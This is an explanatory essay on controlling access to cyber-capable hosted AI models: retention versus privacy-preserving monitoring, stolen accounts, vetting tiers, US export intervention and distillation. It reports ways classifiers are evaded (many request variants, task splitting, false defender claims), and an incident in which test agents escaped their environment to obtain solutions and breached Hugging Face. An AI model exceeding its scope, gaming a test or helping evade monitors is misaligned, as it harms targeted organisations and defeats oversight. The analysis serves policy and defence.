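Shevlane gives two reasons for caution about sharing details of an AI system: the person who shares information can't take it back, and the recipient can easily pass it on. Both reasons also apply to what the system writes. So does his point about good and bad uses, because an exploit that proves a client's server is vulnerable will usually work on other unpatched servers of the same kind.

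The number of such files could be large. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. These results come from OpenAI, and independent verification has been limited. Even a fraction of that number would make storing the exploits a separate security problem, since a thief who copied the researchers' results folder would not need access to the model.

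Unlike stolen tablets, exploits stop working on systems whose owners have fixed the flaw. A provider can't recall an exploit, but it can help make it useless. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of the affected software. It could do this because its own staff had found the flaws. When a customer finds one, the provider may never learn of it, particularly if it has agreed not to keep the customer's requests.

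### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no requests or answers. This appeals to banks, hospitals and law firms, which often can't store confidential records on another company's servers.

Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request while the system is handling it, and OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests from organisations with these arrangements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage rules. But the text of the requests is not kept, so the provider cannot go back and reread earlier requests in light of later ones.

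Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why that chance matters. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a classifier blocks each version 99% of the time, and suppose, unrealistically, that the results are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 versions succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

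A check that catches 99% of single attempts therefore fails about 95% of the time against this attacker, unless the provider notices the roughly 297 blocked attempts. A provider that keeps only the classifier's verdicts could still notice them, because one account would have accumulated hundreds of blocks. Attackers whose individual requests all look innocent are harder to catch. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's concern that requests may each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Detecting such an attack requires a person or an automated system to read the requests together.

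On 9 June 2026, Anthropic started requiring customers of its most capable models to let it store their conversations for 30 days, including customers whose conversations it had not previously stored. It promised that by default none of its staff could read them. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do so, through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they couldn't alter would record each review. Anthropic would normally delete the data after 30 days.

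Many customers refused these terms. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that regulated industries found the requirement hard to meet. Within three months, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime.

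In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default. The temporary exemption covered the generally available Fable models when customers used them in their own internal business applications, and the page did not extend it to Mythos, the restricted line. Leaving Mythos out seems sensible, since a provider most needs a record where it has removed most of the other restrictions. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

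### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its answer to the same problem, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it is meant to find patterns across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

The customer's requests and the model's answers go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to hold the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they identify a risk, OpenAI receives an alert giving only the activity's category and severity, and decides whether to act. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the underlying text to appeal or to help investigate abuse.

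Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider release in September. OpenAI has since added the system to its developer documentation, and it requires customers who combine the system with zero data retention to set up their own storage.

The system still needs a record, but the customer holds it instead of the provider. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the design feasible and thinks verification will be the hard part. He observes that software can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In his account, Anthropic's retention rule gave the provider enough material to investigate a case, while OpenAI's design leaves the case with the customer and sends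 the provider an alert.

That division works well if the customer is honest and one of its employees is not, because the customer can follow up an alert by checking its own files to find the culprit. It works less well if the customer itself is the problem, because the customer then holds the evidence against itself. In the pharmacy example, the supplier's copy of the order exposed a thief who had altered the pharmacy's books. Here the only full copy may be in the customer's storage, and an intruder who took over the customer's cloud account might be able to tamper with it. OpenAI would still have the alerts and could suspend the account because of them, but it couldn't read the content that triggered them.

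The opposite problem is false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle them. A wrongly flagged customer could clear its name by sharing the text, but it chose zero data retention to avoid doing that.

Confidential computing is one way to let software examine data that its operator can't see. The processor works on the data inside a sealed area that the machine's owner can't inspect. With remote attestation, the machine can also prove to an outsider which program it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, presents both as ways to give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because a customer who has verified the current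 program still needs a reason to trust the next version.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Diverting a hosted model usually means diverting an account. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its retention rule. According to Willing, the company had seen attempted misuse involving stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, and said this was difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The stolen account belongs to a respectable firm that has already passed every check, so the thief is treated as a trusted customer.

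In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, the group also resold the access, along with tools and instructions for producing harmful content that the service was supposed to block. The case concerned abusive images, not cyberattacks, but the buyers got access to a hosted model without an approved account and without anyone stealing the weights.

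A stolen key is like a stolen drawing in that its owner still has it and may not notice the theft. But every use of the key passes through the provider and usually appears on the customer's bill. A firm that normally sends 10,000 requests a month and gets charged for 60,000 has a reason to investigate. A careful thief could keep the extra use small, and then detection would depend on the content or origin of the requests. The network restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber limit where requests can come from, but they would not stop an intruder already inside the customer's network.

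### Attackers who claim to be defenders

An attacker can also open an account and lie about what they are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group carried out the intrusion mentioned earlier, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the work into tasks that each looked routine.

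The deception exploited the ambiguity that made Anthropic want to know who was doing security work and under what authorisation. A genuine tester and a spy can both write that the owner has agreed to the test, and the model can't contact the owner to check. With vetting, the provider checks the claim before the conversation starts, using evidence the user can't simply type.

Vetting an organisation doesn't establish whether it has permission to attack a particular target, though. OpenAI tells its customers that approval governs their access to the model, not the scope of a job. A fully approved firm could still use the model to test a server whose owner never agreed. The right to attack the server comes from its owner, and the provider can seldom verify that the owner has granted it.

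The case also gives some support to Anthropic's argument for retention. Its investigators needed a record of requests to see that ones that looked routine separately were part of an espionage campaign. However, the report comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, so outsiders have had only a limited view of how soon the company could have noticed the campaign.

### Agents that exceed their user's scope

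In all of these cases a person misled or bypassed the provider. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, can also exceed its permission without anyone intending it to. A user may be honest about who she is and give the agent a legitimate task, and the agent may still do something that neither she nor the target's owner approved.

Shivam reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals of cyber requests reduced, on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn known flaws into working exploits in a controlled environment. While trying to obtain the test's solutions, the models found flaws in that environment, gained access to the internet and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards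 on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident shows how much depends on the safeguards around the model, and how exposed a provider is when it removes them for its own staff.

OpenAI has since trained and tested its models on the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the training of GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation built to mimic the Hugging Face break-in. On a version of ExploitGym with a honeypot, a term for a decoy that tempts an intruder, Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* gives these results:

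| Model | Stayed in scope | Went out of scope | Out of scope per 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 94.49% | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 99.93% | 0.07% | 7 |

OpenAI ran these tests without the safety instructions that it gives the model in actual use, so the product might do better. The improvement is large, almost 80-fold. But agents work at a scale where small rates add up. If a firm ran 2,000 tasks and each had a 0.07% chance of going out of scope, the chance of at least one violation would be about 75%:

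1 − 0.9993²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75

Real tasks may tempt an agent less often than a honeypot does, in which case the figures overstate the danger. They may also present temptations the test's designers did not anticipate. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and an average can't show how serious the worst violation would be. Seven violations in 10,000 would be tolerable if all were trivial, but might not be if one were a break-in at a hospital.

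A hosted model gives the provider further chances to intervene. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber has checks on whether its behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure. The system also reports to OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. The customer is still responsible for some of the work, because it controls the tools and networks that the agent can reach. OpenAI advises customers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to block the action if the reviewing system is unavailable. If a firm ignores this advice, nothing stops the agent at the edge of the client's network, even if the user and the model have both been vetted.

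### Why withdrawal still works

Someone using a stolen key, a spy who lies about their purpose and an AI agent that has strayed all need the provider's computers for their next step, so the provider can stop them without finding them. Microsoft said it revoked the group's access when it discovered the scheme. Its lawsuit at first named none of the defendants, but to cut them off it only had to cancel the credentials and strengthen its safeguards.

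The provider can also choose how much to withdraw. It can cancel one key and issue the honest customer another, suspend a single analyst, or stop an agent partway through a task. If the fault is in the model, the provider can change it or switch it off for everyone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work on its most powerful unreleased models for about two weeks. It could not have paused work on copies on other people's machines.

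Suspension has little effect on an attacker who can open another account with just an email address. Identity checks make it harder to return, especially if each new account requires a real company with a credible record. This is a practical argument for licensing users, even though the checks can't reveal their intentions.

Timing also limits what the provider can achieve. After it detected GTG-1002, Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts, but didn't retrieve stolen data or erase the code and instructions the group had already received. OpenAI aims only to make malicious use harder at scale with the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models. A provider may react too late to stop an attacker who needs one answer, but it has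 many chances to refuse an attacker who needs thousands.

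## Who gets access to the cyber-capable tiers, and who decides

The provider of a hosted model can refuse access to anyone. For the models that are best at hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic make most access decisions through application schemes whose rules they write themselves. Since June 2026 the US government has also intervened, ordering Anthropic to shut out foreign users and asking OpenAI to hold back a release.

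### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme that gave the engineer with the patched React server different answers at different access levels. In May 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top level, reserved for its most trusted users, to defenders of critical infrastructure. Security researchers still ran into persistent refusals. In OpenAI's own test, the model completed only 57.3% of advanced security requests.

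In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards around general-purpose models, though the models themselves can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows what Red access allows. The prompt asks for a Mac program that gets past the permission prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so an intruder who reads them may not need a password. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue access, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The prompt doesn't mention a client, a test or anybody's consent, so the main safeguard here is OpenAI's earlier decision to approve the account. A mistaken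 approval therefore matters much more in Red than in Blue.

OpenAI now accepts individual applications only for Blue. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. Red is for approved businesses, although a few individuals have access as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, requires another approval on top of Red, as well as the list of approved network addresses. At launch, OpenAI planned to extend the model to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to International Business Times.

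OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users, but on its newest general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 models, only Red users get fewer refusals. Daybreak is off by default, so even an approved firm has to switch it on for particular staff or projects. This limits the damage if someone steals the account of an employee who didn't need Daybreak.

OpenAI has several rules to prevent diversion. Customers may not resell Daybreak access, relay outsiders' requests through it or build it into a product for their own customers. A firm may test a client's server with the client's explicit authorisation, but it may not let the client use the model. OpenAI also warns that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

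### Anthropic's Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of large organisations through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release without better safeguards. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to find and fix flaws in that software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

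The Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, was for security professionals whose legitimate work triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's publicly available models. On 6 October Anthropic expanded it from one level of access to three, added the Mythos models and announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Organisations can apply, and so can individual researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people companies pay to report flaws). Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff write exploits or carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks.

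Anthropic offers the same models in all three of its tiers and varies only the safeguards, whereas OpenAI also withholds its specialised models from its lower tier. A freelance bug hunter can therefore apply to use Mythos, with restrictions, but can't apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic has published fairly detailed requirements for Red Team Access. A security firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw, for example, or with a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm that has neither needs:

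- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses sign-in methods that resist phishing. For access to dangerous pathogens, the Attorney General's office assesses each person. For the cyber-capable tiers, the employer vouches for up to 75 people, which is quicker, but a dishonest employer could vouch for anyone.

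Specialized Access is limited to 25 users. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which of their activities the Red Team tier blocks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Members of the earlier Glasswing project move into this tier because of that membership, so the tier may include companies whose ordinary work would not meet the test for new applicants.

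If the engineer's firm tests other companies' systems, it needs approval for a tier and must separately register the work as a managed service. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude and review everything before the client sees it. The client can't send prompts or read the model's raw answers. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that would let customers prompt the model directly.

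### The two schemes compared

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults and organisations for Blue; businesses for Red; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations only for the two higher tiers |
| What approval unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general-purpose models. Red: fewer refusals on more of them, plus specialised cyber models | Defense: defensive work. Red Team: exploit development and penetration testing. Specialized: high-risk tests of critical systems |
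| What stays blocked or banned | Malicious use, unauthorised targets, resale and access for customers | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference; unapproved client work |
| What the company records | Abuse-monitoring logs by default; GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing | Data retention for all participants, except organisations with an exemption, which can use the models internally with zero data retention |
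| How access ends | Suspension after suspicious activity; individuals who don't meet the account-security rules lose access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies |

Anthropic's retention rule has a potentially large exemption. It applies to organisations already exempt for the Fable or Mythos models, so some of the best-established customers can do high-risk work without Anthropic keeping a transcript.

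Rejected applicants have fewer options than applicants in most public licensing systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each handle complaints about their own decisions. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Under OpenAI's guide, approved users can contact customer support if the system wrongly blocks their work, but the guide gives no procedure for challenging a rejection.

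### Defenders who can't get in

Security professionals complained about refusals well before the newest tiers opened. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing requests from many defenders at high rates. After GPT-6 Cyber came out, The Vanguard USA relayed a TechCrunch report that some researchers felt Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model.

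OpenAI's test partly supports this complaint, since Blue barely changed how many high-risk requests GPT-5.6 Sol completed. But a defender who mostly reviews code or sorts through reported flaws may seldom need to make such requests. The hardest case is an independent researcher who does, because she can't apply for Red under her own name, however good her record is.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) worries about volunteers who maintain open-source software. Large companies with early access can check their own systems, but much of the code those systems depend on comes from projects with no security budget. Their maintainers then have to deal with whatever flaws other people's AI tools find.

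This criticism fits OpenAI's top tier better than Anthropic's programme, which lets maintainers apply for Mythos through Defense Access. Cost is also part of the problem, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. According to The Vanguard USA, it also uses some of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source projects for free. Maintainers can benefit from these patches without access to the model, but they then depend on OpenAI to choose their projects.

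At Anthropic, more careful vetting means longer waits. The company aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target. A firm already dealing with a break-in can't wait that long for a decision, so it needs approval beforehand.

### Washington intervenes

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the national security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and design a framework based on it. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify.

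The testing period could last up to 30 days, after which the developer could release the model to other trusted partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump feared it would stifle innovation. The order put the government's main cybersecurity agency (CISA), the Treasury and the National Security Agency in charge of setting up the tests. The Commerce Department had only a consultative role.

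Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for the development or release of models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section nevertheless creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a licensing system would need.

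Ten days later, before the testing system could have started, Commerce sent Anthropic the letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why the letter was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the tester had used a narrow workaround to find a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

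The government was able to stop foreign access within hours because one company, Anthropic, controlled the computers. But Anthropic had never collected the information it needed to reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off every customer. The vetting schemes would help only partly if this happened again. An individual applicant may have shown Anthropic a passport, but a company's registration number doesn't show the nationalities of its 75 testers.

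Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes an open letter whose signatories argued that the restriction weakened American defenders but did little to constrain adversaries, since other models had similar abilities. It also reports alarm abroad that Washington could switch off technology its allies depend on.

Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities that the federal government had vetted. These accounts leave some doubt about whether officials approved each partner or mainly received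 a list.

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June. On 8 July, the administration cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary tests in early August but did not publish it.

On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view and do not corroborate each other.

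### Was the voluntary system really a licence?

Conner argues that these steps together amounted to a licensing system, though none did alone. The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, which made it difficult for OpenAI to refuse a request to limit GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the limited launch. Its author had argued since the order was signed that the voluntary tests would in practice become compulsory approval.

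The events of June and July fit this argument, particularly the report of a "green light", since a company that needs no approval would not have to wait for it. But they don't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, because it was already running its own vetting schemes and may have had its own reasons to cooperate with officials. The Brennan Center notes that a developer could apparently release a model after the 30 days even if the government still had concerns, but nobody outside the administration and the companies knows what would happen to a developer that did.

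This arrangement also differs from a licence for users. The government mainly decided when and how widely a company could release a model. It had some involvement in who the first users were during the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but a security firm had no public way to apply to the government for access and still had to persuade OpenAI.

### How export law can reach a service

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat some disclosures as exports, so they might apply to a chat service even though the model stays on American computers. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country.

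Commerce can also act against a single company without first consulting the public on a new rule, by sending an "is informed" letter that tells the company it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later.

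It is hard to identify what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, but an export control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair its safeguards.

His suggestion that an answer can itself be controlled technology could justify blocking everything only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. The remaining possibility is that access to the model counts as an export even if the user only asks for a recipe. This reading would support the broad ban, but export rules haven't traditionally covered online services. Rozenshtein says that is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

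Harvard Law Review found further problems in the letter. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it barred nationals of every foreign country. It didn't say which military-intelligence uses it meant. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law seems closer to the government's concern, but Commerce would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic could also have argued that the rules exempt software already widely distributed.

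Other legal routes also have gaps. Commerce could list a type of model as a controlled item, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for weights. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the directive on 23 June, made this argument. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later.

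If Congress defined remote use as an export, Commerce would know it could require a licence, but Congress would still need to specify when a model is dangerous enough to need one and how a foreign defender could qualify. Nationality is a poor substitute for either test. The June directive excluded a Canadian fixing a hospital's network and had no effect on an American criminal until Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

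### A company's permission and a public licence

The regulations for drugs and pathogens set out in advance who needs approval and what duties come with it. Anthropic's Red Team rules come fairly close, since a firm can check most of the required evidence before it applies. OpenAI describes broader considerations, including the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which leave more to the reviewer's judgement. Still, both companies have published more about how they choose users than the administration had by mid-October about how it reviews models.

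Public authority doesn't guarantee a fair hearing either. The June directive arrived without warning, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the government. Affected companies could at least go to court, as Legion Legaltech did. Someone whom Anthropic removes from its programme may have little to argue in court, because they agreed to terms that give the company wide discretion.

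A company's penalties are limited as well. It can close an account and may be able to sue for breach of contract, but it can't threaten anyone with prison the way the explosives law does. Criminal law already covers computer break-ins, but a security firm that carelessly lends its access to an unapproved partner mainly risks losing that access. That loss is serious for a penetration-testing firm that depends on the model, but much less so for a front company created to get one powerful exploit.

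The two schemes also treat the same person differently. An individual with Defense Access gets Mythos with some safeguards relaxed, but an individual with Daybreak Blue gets no relaxation on OpenAI's flagship. A firm that one company has removed can apply to the other. But when the DEA revokes a pharmacy's registration, every lawful supplier has to refuse it. To get the same effect for cyber models, the providers would need a common register, or at least a duty to tell one another about serious misuse. With a common register, however, one wrong decision would lock an honest researcher out everywhere.

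Companies have practical advantages as gatekeepers. They run the models, can see at least some of the misuse, and can change a rule within days. The government would have to build much of the expertise for this role. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired too few experts and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

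OpenAI went along with the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but objected to government approval as a long-term default. The June episode supports this objection as far as it concerns unpublished standards and case-by-case decisions, but it is a weaker argument against public rules in general. OpenAI already makes its own customers wait for approval, and it has a commercial interest in continuing to decide who gets access. Its objection was also to government approval of a launch, so it doesn't settle whether the state should license the people who use the riskiest features afterwards.

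Two days before the directive arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block any model found unacceptably risky in that testing, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to supply the standards and the process. Conner would add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. He gives the example of an administration that secretly names one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other.

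These proposals mostly concern control over models, but the government is already involved in deciding which users get Specialized Access. Anthropic takes applications, reviews them with the government and can later withdraw access. Its guide doesn't explain what the officials check, whether they can veto an applicant, or where a rejected firm could challenge their advice. A firm that wants to test a power grid is therefore reviewed by both Anthropic and the government but can read only Anthropic's rules.

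## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A customer can save every answer a hosted model writes, and several thousand of them can help train another model. This process, called distillation, passes on some of the hosted model's abilities while its weights stay on the provider's computers.

### Training on someone else's answers

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. To distil a hosted model, a developer chooses prompts that exercise a particular ability, such as thousands of short programs that each contain a flaw. The developer sends these to the teacher, saves the answers, usually throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller ones that cost less to run.

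A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable:

**maximise Σ log P_student(teacher's answer | prompt)**

The sum covers all the saved examples. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the student at first gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Its chance of writing this answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. If training raises these probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the chance rises to about 0.65.

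*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces this method to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large collection of models. Hinton and colleagues' *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gave it a more powerful form, in which the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to all possible answers, not only from the answer it chooses.

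*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) has a small example with four possible labels for a picture. An ordinary training label says only "dog". The teacher gives dog 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion, so its probabilities also contain information about what a dog resembles. The last two numbers are too small to teach the student much, so engineers flatten the distribution with a setting called the temperature, T:

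**softened probability of a label = p^(1/T) ÷ Σ p^(1/T)**

At T = 5, dog falls to 58% and cat rises to 37%, while cow gets about 4% and car about 1%. The student trains to match these softened probabilities.

The extra information in a teacher model's full probabilities can make a student model much more accurate. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of its usual data. It classified 44.5% of the test segments correctly when trained with ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained with a teacher's full probabilities, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data.

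Most APIs don't return the model's full probabilities for each token, so someone who distils a hosted model usually has only the text. Asking the same question many times gives a rough estimate of the probabilities, but each repetition costs money and adds an entry to the provider's log. A model's written reasoning is often more useful, because the student model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

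### Recovering the weights themselves

A distilled student has its own weights and often differs from its teacher in size and design. Recovering the teacher's weights from its answers is a separate problem, and researchers have solved only a small part of it. Carlini and colleagues' *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered only the final layer of models that companies were selling access to. That layer converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token, and an outsider who obtains enough scores can infer the layer's weights from them.

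The researchers made sure the affected services had defences in place before publishing. Another team had found the same weakness independently, which suggests that attackers could have found it too. But an attacker who wants a model's abilities has little need for its exact weights, so distillation is the more practical threat.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a prompt and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had used proxy services that resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with unrelated requests.

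A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It covered seven laboratories and much larger numbers:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
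| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, long tasks, software engineering |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding and agent sessions |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts from middlemen who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's replies, and saving at least some of the exchanges as training data.

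Some of the alleged techniques go beyond copying answers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to score other answers against a rubric. A developer can use such scores to train a student model by trial and error, without imitating the teacher's wording. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

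Anthropic says it matched account data to particular researchers and to the public profiles of senior staff. These details are specific, but outsiders can't easily check them because the logs belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China.

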